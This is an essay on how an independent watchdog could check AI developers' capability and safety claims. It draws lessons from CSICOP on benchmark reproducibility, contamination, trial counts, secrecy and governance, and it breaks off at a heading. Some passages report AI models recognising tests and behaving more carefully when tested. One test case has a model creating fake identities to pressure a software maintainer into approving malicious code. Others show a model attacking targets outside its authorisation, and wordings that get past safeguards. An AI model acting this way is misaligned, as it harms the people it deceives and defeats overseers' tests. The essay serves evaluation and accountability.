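In December 2024, for example, OpenAI announced its o3 model and reported a score above 25 percent on FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark it had paid Epoch AI to build. Epoch tested the version released to customers in April 2025 and got about 10 percent. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used more computing power, a better set-up or a different selection of problems. OpenAI staff said they had tuned the released version for speed and everyday use. Both scores may have been correct, but the higher one did not reflect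 how the released version performed.

A watchdog should publish its prompts, settings, dates and the exact model version, and ask the developer for the same details. It could run the test twice, once with the developer's settings to see whether the score can be reproduced, and once with the settings an ordinary customer gets.

Test questions that leak into a model's training data can raise its score without anyone intending it. An outsider can look for this by writing new questions of the same kind. In 2024, Hugh Zhang and colleagues wrote more than a thousand new problems to match a popular benchmark of school arithmetic. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, which suggests that they had partly memorized the old ones. The leading models of the time hardly dropped at all. A watchdog could test any public model this way, but it would have to keep its questions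 private afterward because developers might otherwise train on them.

Repeated trials can reveal a weakness that is not apparent from an average score. Suppose a model has a 97 percent chance of answering any question correctly on each try, and its errors are independent. If a tester asks every question five times, the model will get all five answers right on only about 86 percent of the questions.

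A watchdog can ask a model each question several times, with small changes in the wording, and measure how far its score drops when only questions it answers correctly every time are counted. The drop will be smaller if the errors cluster on particular questions. A company that wants to use a model for a task every day cares more about this stricter score than about the score on a single try.

### When the model is not public

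Developers can refuse to let even a government institute test an unreleased model. In September, *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to Britain's AI Security Institute. In December, a Foreign Office minister told Parliament in a written answer that the institute "continues to test the world's most capable models prior to their deployment" (UK Parliament, *USA*, 2026). Both statements can be true, because the minister did not say that the institute tests every model.

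Evaluators may also have too little access to run the tests they need. Transformer reported that when OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in the spring of 2026, the UK AI Security Institute had not been able to run the tests needed to "verify the effectiveness of the final configuration" of the model's safeguards. An evaluator may therefore test a model extensively and still know little about the version that customers receive. If an announcement says "tested by the UK AI Security Institute", a watchdog should ask which version the institute tested.

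A watchdog could check some claims about unreleased models from published output, without access to the models themselves. It could write new problems, seal the answers, and invite the developer to return its model's solutions within a few hours. This would not show whether people had helped the model. The developer could also decline, though it would have little to lose by taking part if it were confident in its announcement. In mathematics, the watchdog could even use unsolved problems, since it can check a proof without knowing one beforehand.

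Otherwise, the watchdog's best option is to wait. It can record the claim and the reported settings on the day of the announcement, then test the model when it goes on sale. If the company never releases the model, the claim remains unconfirmed, which does not mean it is false.

### Why safety claims need so many trials

One good demonstration can show that a model can do something. But a safety claim is usually a claim that something will not happen, and no number of clean trials can prove that. They can only put an upper limit on how often it happens.

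Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer at some unknown rate *p*. The chance that it gives none in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper limit on *p* is the rate at which that chance falls to 5 percent, and for large *n* it comes to roughly

*p* = 3 / *n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 100 trials without a failure, the true rate could be as high as 3 percent, and after 1,000 it could be as high as 0.3 percent. To exclude a rate of 1 in 10,000, a tester needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. If one failure occurs, the limit rises to about 4.7 / *n*, and the tester needs about 47,000 trials.

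Even at a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, a chatbot that receives a million requests of the relevant kind each day would fail 100 times a day. Running the trials on a public product is fairly quick, because a program can send the prompts. Reading the answers takes longer. At one a minute, a person would need 500 hours to read 30,000, so testers commonly use another model to grade them. If that model misses half of the dangerous answers, a clean result gives a limit of 6 / *n* instead of 3 / *n*.

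The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble actual use. That is reasonable for accidents, such as a medical chatbot occasionally recommending a harmful dose, but not for deliberate attacks, because attackers don't choose prompts at random. Someone who finds a wording that gets past the safeguards can reuse and share it. A model could pass 30,000 ordinary trials and still fail every time someone uses that wording.

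An outsider without special access can refute the claim that a model never does something by finding one failure that other people can reproduce, however many successful trials the developer has run. A watchdog can therefore test a particular assurance by seriously trying to break it, and report how much effort the attempt took, though it can't confirm that the product is safe.

Models may also detect that they are being tested. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues gave several models transcripts from both tests and real use, and asked which were which. The best model did much better than chance, though not quite as well as people. If a model behaves more carefully when it seems to be in a test, its good behavior there is weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

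An outsider's test results can be hard to interpret if the model recognizes that it is being tested. Bot Mutiny reported that in July 2026, during a test by Britain's AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 created fake identities to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malicious code. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm. When it later replayed the scenario, newer Claude models attacked less often, but their output more often included remarks that they seemed to be in a test. Anthropic may have improved the models' behavior, the models may have become better at recognizing tests, or both.

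A watchdog can make its trials look more like ordinary use by taking prompts from consenting customers and using accounts the developer cannot identify. It still can't be sure that the model hasn't detected the test, because an outsider using the public product sees only the model's answers. Researchers inside a company can also look at the model's internal activity for signs of detection.

### How fast is Anthropic's research going?

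Some of the most important claims an AI company makes are about itself. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. METR, which had access to a private version of the same report, found the claim stated with less certainty there. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was a speedup of just under twofold. The company thought this estimate more likely too high than too low, but also said that a figure above two was plausible. METR calculated from one of the private report's indicators that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97.

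Readers of the public report could not have discovered this difference. It mattered in practice because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of progress that AI plausibly caused.

METR published its own assessment on November 5. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The main published evidence came from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores into one number. Since October 2025 the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

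Some of this uncertainty comes from the index. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that other companies might tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, had earlier tried to find out why Anthropic's index differed from Epoch AI's public one, but could not get a clear explanation. His best guess was that Anthropic's index contained more programming tasks.

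Outsiders can plot the scores of public models themselves, but without scores from unreleased models they might reach a different conclusion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, conceded that someone looking only at public models could argue for a single jump, when Anthropic introduced its Mythos model, with no lasting change in the rate of progress. He thought the scores from unreleased models ruled this out. If so, a watchdog without access to those scores could have missed the acceleration even if it did its work well.

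METR also guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the current speed-up, though it called this judgment substantially uncertain. This claim has the least public evidence behind it. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, pointed out that Anthropic had redacted METR's reasons for it. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the project and did not see the unredacted report, and so could not check those reasons either.

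She then showed what such a number would imply. If AI alone has doubled the rate of progress, it must have made researchers' labor far more than twice as productive, because progress also depends on computing power. Her rough model puts the gain at four to nine times, or perhaps ten after allowing for easy discoveries running out. That is surprisingly close to the twelvefold gain Anthropic staff had informally reported, but staff estimates are weak support. In a 2025 experiment by METR, experienced programmers thought AI tools had made them about 20 percent faster when the tools had slowed them by 19 percent.

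The full evidence might not settle the question either. METR wrote that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were unsure how to put it together. Before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable. METR disclosed that a member of its team had discussed a role with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

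Confidentiality sometimes removes less information. For its earlier study of whether AI agents could run without permission inside four companies, METR reported that, except where noted, none of the redacted information was important to its conclusions.

A House of Commons committee has tried to see the missing evidence. Pip White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused to give the committee the unredacted report in an exchange of letters on December 4, 2026, titled *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. White accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off. Liam Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied that commercial secrecy was a reason not to publish the material, but did not justify withholding it from a committee that would keep it confidential. He asked for a copy by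 December 11.

Byrne's argument is good, but a private watchdog could not make it because it lacks Parliament's public duty to examine such risks. A charity also cannot threaten the same consequences as a parliamentary committee. If the committee gets the report, outsiders will still have to trust someone else's reading of it, but they will be able to compare the committee's reading with METR's.

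Outsiders can also check claims against company filings. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, and in early November it told investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. On November 10 it amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models, not what it had observed in current ones. American law punishes companies that mislead investors in filings, so they have a reason to be careful. A watchdog can compare a company's filings with its press releases and safety reports, and ask it to explain any differences.

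### What employees can add

An employee may know things that no outside test will reveal, for example that the company ran a safety test five times and published the best result, or that managers shortened an evaluation to meet a release date. Employees can also tell an evaluator which internal records exist, so the evaluator knows what to request.

Insiders who speak out take considerable risks. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticize it, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after the report and released former employees from the promise. Ordinary confidentiality agreements still apply, and a company can sue someone who takes documents.

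California's AI safety law, SB 53, gives some protection to employees whose work includes assessing or managing the most serious safety risks. The company may not punish them for reporting a substantial danger or a breach of the law to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people within the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports. But these provisions do not cover reports to journalists or private watchdogs, and they do not protect an engineer with no safety duties who notices a misleading benchmark score.

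The European Union's whistleblower rules have covered breaches of its AI Act since August 2026. They can protect a person who goes public, but usually only if the authorities failed to act on an earlier report or the danger is imminent. Someone who tells a watchdog that a capability claim is exaggerated might have no protection in the EU or the United States, because exaggeration is often neither dangerous nor clearly illegal. They would need legal advice before handing over anything confidential.

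An insider can also be mistaken, know only part of what happened or hold a grudge. CSICOP's own whistleblower, Dennis Rawlins, was right about the statistics of the Mars test but unreliable in several of his other accusations, which his colleagues used as a reason to ignore his point about the statistics. A watchdog has to judge each of an insider's statements separately and look for evidence that doesn't depend on the insider's character.

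An insider can sometimes point the watchdog to evidence it can gather from the public product. If an employee says that a safeguard fails when a user writes in a particular language, the watchdog can try that language itself, without the company's test records. It can then publish the result, taking care over dangerous answers, and other people can check it without learning who suggested the test.

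## Where does the comparison between paranormal claims and AI claims fail?

CSICOP's investigators usually expected the claims they examined to be false, and they were usually right. A watchdog that expected the same of AI developers' claims would often be wrong, and could misread the evidence even when it had all the evidence it needed.

### How often the claims are true

The base rate for a kind of claim is the share of such claims that turn out to be true. It affects how far anyone should trust a test result. When Beauregard applied Bayes' theorem to the paranormal, he assumed that a true claim would always produce the expected evidence. Real tests miss some true claims, so the formula needs another term:

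*P* = *A* × *S* / (*A* × *S* + (1 − *A*) × *L*)

*P* is the probability that a claim that passes the test is true, and *A* is the base rate of true claims. *S* is the chance that a true claim passes, and *L* is the chance that a false one does. For a claim that fails, 1 − *S* replaces *S* and 1 − *L* replaces *L*.

Suppose a watchdog checks 1,000 claims with a test that passes 80 percent of true claims and 5 percent of false ones.

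| Base rate | True claims that pass | False claims that pass | Chance of being true after a pass | Chance of being true after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | about 1 | about 50 | 1.6% | 0.02% |
| 1 in 2 | 400 | 25 | 94% | 17% |

If only one paranormal claim in 1,000 is true, someone who passes a test of psychic powers is still very unlikely to be psychic, so it makes sense to look for a flaw in the test. A debunker who rejected all 1,000 claims without testing any would be wrong about only one.

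If half the claims are true, that debunker would make 500 mistakes. Even a careful watchdog would be wrong about 100 of the 575 failed claims if it called them all false. Such mistakes can do harm. If a watchdog wrongly told companies that an AI model could not find flaws in their software, they might put off fixing the flaws.

If a second test's errors are independent of the first's, a claim that fails both has only about a 4 percent chance of being true. But if the claim failed the first test because the testers wrote poor prompts, repeating the test with the same prompts would add very little evidence.

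Nobody has measured the base rate for AI developers' claims, and it surely differs between a published proof and a slogan such as "our safest model yet". Parapsychologists would also reject a base rate of 1 in 1,000 for their own field. But in mathematics, at least, many AI claims have proved true. Although Thomas Bloom publicly corrected OpenAI's false post about Erdős problems in 2025, his later paper *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) calls AI solutions to three famous Erdős problems "a watershed moment". It adds that many of the other Erdős problems AI had solved were obscure and needed only small changes to known techniques. Bloom judged each claim on its evidence, and a watchdog could do the same without knowing the exact base rate.

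### Verdicts that expire

A verdict on what AI can do may be out of date within months, whereas a sound 1980 test of horoscopes is still informative because astrology has changed little since.

Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the benchmark's hardest section, is a good example. Mathematicians, mostly professors and postdoctoral researchers, each turned several weeks of research into a problem whose answer a computer could check. Sina's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), a Chinese news report, put the best score at about 5 percent when Tier 4 came out in July 2025. Wolf (2025), in *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*, gave 6.3 percent that month, which corresponds to three of the 48 unpublished problems.

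| Date | Leading model | Tier 4 score | Version of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | o4-mini | about 5–6% | Original |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 13% | Original |
| Early 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | Original |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 88% | Corrected |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | Corrected |

The October score comes from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, and the June score from Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). OpenAI reported the last score itself, in its announcement *GPT-6 Astra*. Astra also solved the one Tier 4 problem that no AI had solved before, and Epoch declared the section saturated, meaning it was now so easy that it no longer distinguished between the best models. Epoch had once warned that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades.

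The early scores were low partly because of flaws in the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that an audit found errors in 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems. In Tier 4, Epoch corrected twelve problems and removed seven, and models' scores rose across the whole benchmark. According to the changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, Epoch raised the token limit tenfold in November 2025 because models kept reaching it, and found in January 2026 that its grading program had rejected correct answers to one Tier 4 problem.

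But these changes can't explain most of the rise. The corrected Tier 4 has 41 unpublished problems, and Epoch left at least 29 of them unchanged. A score of 97.6 percent means 40 correct answers, so Astra must have solved at least 28 of the unchanged problems. When Tier 4 came out, all the models together had solved three.

A negative verdict lasts longer if it is limited to particular models. In *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, Epoch AI combined the results of more than 100 runs of several models. GPT-5 solved 46 percent of the problems at least once in 32 runs, but only one of these had not been solved in any of the other runs. That was good evidence that giving GPT-5 more attempts would not help much. By June 2026 Claude Fable 5 had scored 87 percent on the easier three tiers of the corrected benchmark. Epoch's conclusion about the earlier models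 still stood, because Epoch had made no prediction about later ones.

A verdict on an AI model may soon stop being useful, even if it states when the model was tested. In April 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had said was too dangerous for general release. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that by mid-May the institute had tested a newer version, which succeeded in three of ten attempts at a simulated attack that no model had completed before. Anyone still relying on the April results would have underestimated the danger.

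Verdicts about what a company did last much longer than verdicts about what AI models can do. OpenAI's 2025 post misdescribed GPT-5's work on the Erdős problems, and the later successes of other models don't change that.

### Warnings as well as boasts

A stage psychic had little reason to understate his powers, but AI developers have reasons both to overstate and to understate what their models can do. A high estimate of a model's abilities attracts customers and investors, while a low estimate of its dangers may keep it below a threshold in the company's safety policy or weaken the case for regulation. METR's criticism of Anthropic's risk report concerned a possible understatement of this kind.

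Warnings of danger are hard to judge because they can also serve as advertisements. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it said the model could find and exploit software flaws, and it started a program costing more than $100 million to help secure critical software. According to The Star's *Mythos AI alarm bells* (2026), Trump adviser David Sacks said the world had to take the threat seriously but accused Anthropic of "a history of scare tactics". Security specialist Alex Stamos also thought the threat was real but mocked the company's "marketing schtick".

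Other critics doubted the claim itself. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objected that Anthropic had not compared Mythos with existing security tools or given a false-positive rate, the share of harmless code that a tool wrongly reports as flawed. AI Now Institute's *Safety first puts Anthropic ahead in game of AI spin* also quotes the commentator Henry Ajder, who thought the claims "appear to be substantial". Gary Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, bet that the model was "probably not as bad as they say", but acknowledged that he had not been able to try it.

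The government's test supported Anthropic on the central point. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps, although other models had been improving quickly too. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* examines a different argument from skeptics, who pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cybersecurity benchmarks and that GPT-5.5's release had not led to a catastrophe. That is some evidence against the most alarming predictions, but a model can be very good at attacking software without anyone having used it to cause a disaster.

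The industry's history gave people a reason to doubt Anthropic's warning about Claude Mythos. In 2019 OpenAI said its language model GPT-2 was too dangerous to release, and much of the industry scoffed. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* argues that Anthropic had much better evidence this time, including thousands of flaws the model had found in operating systems and browsers. A watchdog that judged the Mythos warning by the GPT-2 one would have missed this difference. A warning can be sincere, accurate and good for business at once, so establishing the company's motive does not settle whether the warning is true. Khlaaf's questions about false positives and rival tools are more useful because testing can answer them.

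An outside tester can also understate what a model can do. In ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games run by the ARC Prize Foundation, players must work out the rules themselves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7 percent with the foundation's standard software, which let it carry forward only the notes it had chosen to write. The same model scored 99.9 percent with software that used OpenAI's own tools for preserving its earlier reasoning.

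The standard software allows a fair comparison between companies, while the second version better shows what a customer could achieve with OpenAI's tools. The foundation now publishes both scores. A watchdog that published only the lower score might have accused OpenAI of exaggerating, even though the two organizations had measured different things.

Sometimes the higher score is misleading. GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that models might have seen those flaws in training, so it built a second test from flaws of the previous three months. Astra scored 39 percent on the second test, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, fell from 78.5 percent to 5.5 percent. The newer flaws may have been harder to exploit, so memorization may not explain the whole drop. But the perfect score alone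 would still exaggerate how well Astra handled unfamiliar flaws.

### Who speaks for science?

CSICOP could rely on a scientific consensus about many of its targets, such as horoscopes, which most astronomers clearly rejected. Even so, Truzzi objected to CSICOP's "serving as gatekeepers on maverick claims" and presenting itself as the representative of science. His remark appears in Daniel Caldwell's collection *Parapsychology, Anomalies, Science, Skepticism, and CSICOP*, which Caldwell compiled largely to criticize organized skeptics.

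An AI watchdog would often have no expert consensus to represent. Independent experts disagreed about Mythos, and the people who knew most about it worked for Anthropic. Support from famous computer scientists would not let the watchdog settle such a dispute, because equally famous ones could support the other side.

The watchdog could instead find people who know the subject of a particular claim. Jay Pantone, a mathematician at Marquette University, wrote the last Tier 4 problem to be solved. Sina reports that he said earlier AI systems had looked for numerical shortcuts, whereas Astra's solution was close to his own. He could judge Astra's mathematics without knowing how Astra worked.

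Mathematicians have also organized this kind of judgment on a larger scale, in the second round of a project called First Proof. They supplied ten research problems that they had solved but never published. The organizers ran four AI systems themselves and sent the 39 resulting proofs to thirty expert referees. Two or three referees read each proof without knowing its source. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, seven of the ten problems got at least one passing grade. This method uses experts from outside the companies, but they have to repeat the work for every new system.

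Developers sometimes want such outside judgment too. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* explains that the company drew on advice from an independent group at the Institute for Advanced Study for its October release of mathematical results. This gives mathematicians some influence over how companies present results, though companies can still decide which advice to follow.

### Money and secrecy

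Most psychics had little money, although Geller could afford to sue CSICOP. A large AI developer can far outspend the body that checks its claims. The program Anthropic launched with Mythos cost about fifteen times the 2024 revenue of the Center for Inquiry, CSICOP's parent organization.

Testing an AI model can also be expensive. CSICOP tested Natasha Demkina with seven volunteers. The ARC Prize Foundation spent about $26,000 on the run in which Astra scored 62.7 percent. FrontierMath Erdős allows a model $300 for each of 68 problems, so testing one model can cost up to $20,400. A small watchdog could not afford many such tests and would be tempted to let developers pay.

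An evaluator paid by a developer can still publish an unflattering result. In July 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI paid Epoch AI to test its Grok 4 model and supplied free computing credits. Epoch disclosed the payment, kept control of what it published, and reported a Tier 4 score of 2 percent. It also reported that technical errors had affected eight of the 48 attempts, so the score may have been too low. This is only one case, and an evaluator that depends on further payments may be less willing to publish a poor score.

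Developers can also argue that secrecy protects the public. Geller could refuse to perform in front of a magician, but he could not plausibly argue that letting one watch would endanger anyone. Anthropic could reasonably argue that releasing Mythos might help criminals, but Khlaaf objected that withholding it stopped independent experts from checking the company's claims. Both points can be right, so a watchdog would have to consider whether a company could safely give a few trusted testers access.

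Competitors and customers partly offset the developers' power. Competitors are wealthy and have good reason to find mistakes in a developer's claims. When OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra, for example, it published scores from its own tests of several Claude models on a medical benchmark. A watchdog would need to check a competitor's tests too, but they give it more results to compare. Developers also sell to businesses that can measure whether a product works, whereas Geller's career in America took off after *Time* debunked him.

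### The burden of proving a negative

In the last issue of his journal, *Zetetic Scholar* (1987), Truzzi explained what a critic has to prove. Someone who merely doubts a claim, saying only that the claimant has not proved it, needs no evidence. But a critic who says the claim is false, or that a particular error produced the result, is also making a claim and has to support it. Truzzi called critics who failed to do so pseudo-skeptics. He thought an unusual counter-explanation, such as that a subject in a telepathy experiment had heard a sound too high for normal ears, needed especially strong evidence.

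If a critic discovers that someone in such an experiment had a chance to cheat, this disproves any statement that the experiment was airtight and makes the result less convincing, but it does not show that the person cheated. Truzzi allowed that if the person had cheated before, most people could reasonably conclude that they had cheated again. He also criticized believers who expected skeptics to disprove every piece of evidence ever offered for a claim.

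His argument applies well to the suspicions about OpenAI and FrontierMath. OpenAI had access to 28 of the 48 unpublished problems in the original Tier 4, along with their solutions. Critics could fairly say that this access made its scores weaker evidence, but they would have needed to show that it had raised the scores before claiming so.

Epoch had kept the other 20 problems from OpenAI, so it could test whether access to the rest had helped. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25 percent of the problems OpenAI could see and 55 percent of those it could not. If access had helped, the model should have done better on the problems OpenAI could see. The samples were too small for the difference to be statistically significant, so the result does not rule out a small advantage, but it does not support the accusation.

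The claim that a model cannot do something also needs evidence. If a model fails a watchdog's test, the watchdog has shown only that the model failed with the prompts, tools and time limits used in that test. To claim that the model cannot do the task, the watchdog would need evidence that more capable testers would fail too, including testers using the developer's recommended settings.

Adamczewski and Bloom warn that their scores may substantially underestimate AI models' mathematical ability. In their test, GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 open problems and four other AI systems solved none. A model has to write its proof in Lean, so it might find the right argument but run out of money while translating it, especially if Lean's library lacks a standard result that the proof needs.

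"This model is safe" is also a negative claim, and the developer making it has to support it. In one test, OpenAI gave models a hacking task that was difficult or impossible to complete within their instructions. Without the usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked something outside its authorized target 48 percent of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. This is strong evidence of improvement on this test, but how low a failure rate it establishes depends on the number of trials.

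A critic who replies that a model is unsafe has to support that claim too. Without evidence, the critic can still say that the company has not shown its model to be safe. That statement is often more accurate than a flat claim that the model is safe or unsafe, and it may be reason enough for a regulator to delay a release.

Truzzi also thought that scientists could ignore an unproved claim until better evidence arrived. Physicists lose almost nothing by ignoring a claimed perpetual motion machine, but it would be dangerous for a hospital to ignore an unproved warning that AI can break into its computers. This suggests that a watchdog that reports "not proved" should also say what people would risk by acting as if the claim were false.

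### What carries over

Despite these differences, some of the problems CSICOP dealt with, such as showmanship, recur in AI. OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra as "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". In OpenAI's own table, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored higher on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (65.7 against 61.2) and on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions, though Astra led on many other tests. Readers could not tell from the slogan which tests counted, and a watchdog could have pointed this out within minutes by reading the full announcement.

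Selective reporting also affects both paranormal and AI claims. In a 2026 lecture to the International Congress of Mathematicians, the Fields medalist Terence Tao said of AI's results on open problems that "successes are announced and failures are not." Without a list of the problems a system attempted, nobody can calculate its success rate. To avoid this, Adamczewski and Bloom chose their 68 problems in advance and reported every outcome. Kurtz left a similar gap by not publishing his student experiments on psychic powers, even though the results were negative.

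Reporters and commentators can also repeat a company's account too readily, as newspapers once repeated stories about Geller. *Against credulous AI hype*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that readers should treat the documents released with a new model as advertising. It criticizes an article on Mythos by the podcast host Rob Wiblin for mostly restating Anthropic's claims without analyzing them. The essay also concedes that an advertisement can be true, and the government's tests of Mythos support that point.

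Finally, experts can be confident about subjects they have not studied. Hyman once complained that "very few of the scientific critics have examined even one" of parapsychology's experimental reports. With AI, it can be harder to notice when a question falls outside an expert's field. When FrontierMath came out in November 2024, Tao looked at some of its research problems and thought the hardest might hold up AI for several years. He was extremely well qualified to judge how difficult they were for a mathematician, but that was a different question from how quickly AI would learn to solve them. Within 19 months, a model had solved 87 percent of the corrected version of the original set.

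## How would an AI watchdog that learned from CSICOP be set up?

An AI watchdog could keep CSICOP's independence from the people it checked and its skill with journalists, but choose leaders, run tests and correct mistakes differently. Three other organizations have handled some of these matters better. Consumer Reports tests products for American shoppers. Cochrane is an international network that reviews the evidence on medical treatments. Data Colada is a blog where the professors Uri Simonsohn, Leif Nelson and Joe Simmons examine published behavioral science research. The methods of these three organizations may not suit AI companies, so the rules proposed here are inferences.

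Consumer Reports gets most of its money from its readers. Its *Financials* shows revenue of $244 million in the year to May 2025, 85 percent of it from subscriptions and other sales. But it had lost $17.5 million on its operations the year before, and its membership fell by about 5 percent to 4.6 million. Cochrane's central charity had an income of £10.5 million in 2024, according to the Charity Commission's *Charity overview*. It sells access to its library of reviews through the publisher Wiley, and many of its local and specialist groups find their own funding. The Data Colada professors have university jobs and investigate without pay.

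### Who votes, and who may join

Kurtz chaired CSICOP for more than two decades, and its Fellows had no vote. Cochrane has more than 10,000 members, who elect most of its trustees. Trustees serve three-year terms and can't serve more than eight years without a three-year break. Cochrane's *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements* records that two of the three sitting trustees who stood again in 2024 lost their seats.

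An AI watchdog could not safely open its membership to everyone, because a large developer's employees could outvote the other members. It could instead give a vote to anyone who had worked on one of its published checks in the past three years and had no financial stake in a developer. At first these voters would be few, and the founders would know most of them. They would elect the board but would not vote on verdicts, which the people who did the checks would sign. CSICOP removed Rawlins as a Fellow by a ballot that one voter said he had misunderstood, so the watchdog would give written reasons and a hearing before removing anyone from a position.

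Cochrane is strict about industry staff. An older version of its rules, the *Commercial sponsorship policy*, barred people from a review if a company with a financial interest in the outcome had employed them in the previous three years. The same rule at an AI watchdog would exclude many of the people who best understand how a test can go wrong, because someone who left a developer in 2023 never worked there on anything like today's models.

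A reasonable compromise would let current and recent employees of AI developers advise the watchdog in writing, but not vote, run tests or score answers. The watchdog would publish their advice and their employers' names beside its report. It would still lose some expertise, because many employees could not speak openly about their work.

Cochrane's *Conflict of interest policy* relies on disclosure for non-financial interests, such as opinion pieces a person has written. An AI watchdog's leaders could likewise list their public statements about pausing or accelerating AI. Readers could then check whether the watchdog's verdicts favored the leaders' stated views, though disclosure would not remove any bias.

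### What it checks

CSICOP gave up sponsoring research in 1981, and its critics said this let it find fault without risk. An AI watchdog would soon run out of money if it tested everything itself, but it could mostly review others' published evidence and run a few tests of its own each year.

A review can be powerful if the reviewer has the raw data. In *[141] Data Falsificada #5*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2026) compared two data files from an experiment on folding T-shirts, both supplied by one of its authors. The number of shirts differed for 29 of the 159 people who appeared in both files. Random errors should go in both directions, so they checked whether the changes favored the study's hypothesis, and they concluded that the data showed evidence of fraud. They posted their data and code so anyone could repeat the comparison. An AI watchdog could do similar work if developers published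 results for each task, not only the average.

Cochrane reviewers publish a protocol before they start a review, which makes it harder to change the question after seeing the answer. But careful editing takes time. Cochrane published 280 reviews and updates in 2024, down from 410 the year before, and attributed the drop mainly to the workload at a new central editorial office. An AI watchdog with a similar bottleneck would publish many of its verdicts after people had stopped using the models.

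CSICOP's UFO investigators picked the most prominent cases, so their results revealed little about the rest. A watchdog could keep a public log of the capability and safety claims in every frontier developer's launch announcements. It would check some claims because many people were relying on them, and choose others at random. Random selection would give a first estimate of how often such claims are true, and would help the watchdog answer a developer who felt singled out. However, the watchdog would have to spend money checking some claims that few people cared about.

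### Replies and corrections

The professors who run Data Colada send a draft to the researchers it discusses seven days before posting it, under their *Policy on Soliciting Feedback From Authors* (2019). They fix mistakes and link to any reply. An AI watchdog should do the same, although this would also give a developer's lawyers and publicists a week's notice.

Without such contact, a watchdog can publish a serious error, as Consumer Reports did in 2007. On January 4, it announced that 10 of 12 infant car seats had protected poorly in simulated side-on crashes at 38 miles per hour. An outside laboratory had run the tests, and KPBS (2007) reported that the force of the crashes was much greater than the magazine believed. Consumer Reports withdrew the article on January 18, a day after evidence of the error emerged.

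Consumer Reports then hired two independent experts, including a former research director at the federal agency that regulates car seats, and gave them its documents. They traced the mistake mainly to its decision to develop the test without consulting widely. The Auto Channel's *Consumer Reports Strengthens its Policies* (2007) links this decision partly to a long-standing policy of limiting contact with government and industry to protect its independence. One of the experts, Brian O'Neill, told The Honolulu Advertiser that the organization should "be much more open when it is devising new tests."

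A watchdog can discuss its methods with a developer and stay independent, as long as the developer has no veto. It should also consult rival developers and university researchers, because the developer being examined will tend to notice only the faults in the methods that hurt it.

Simonsohn, one of the Data Colada professors, studied how the car-seat error affected online auctions of the seats. Knowledge at Wharton reports that bids for a seat fell by 12 percent when it dropped four places in the faulty ratings, which was the average change.

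Consumer Reports handled the correction well, apologizing in letters and emails to nearly six million subscribers and explaining the error in its May issue. Kurtz and his colleagues took five and a half years to correct their article on Mars. An AI watchdog could promise to post a correction within two weeks of confirming an error, send it to everyone who received the original, and let an outsider investigate serious mistakes. An opponent's lawyers might quote that investigation in court, but evidence that the watchdog had hidden an error would be more damaging.

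### Income limits

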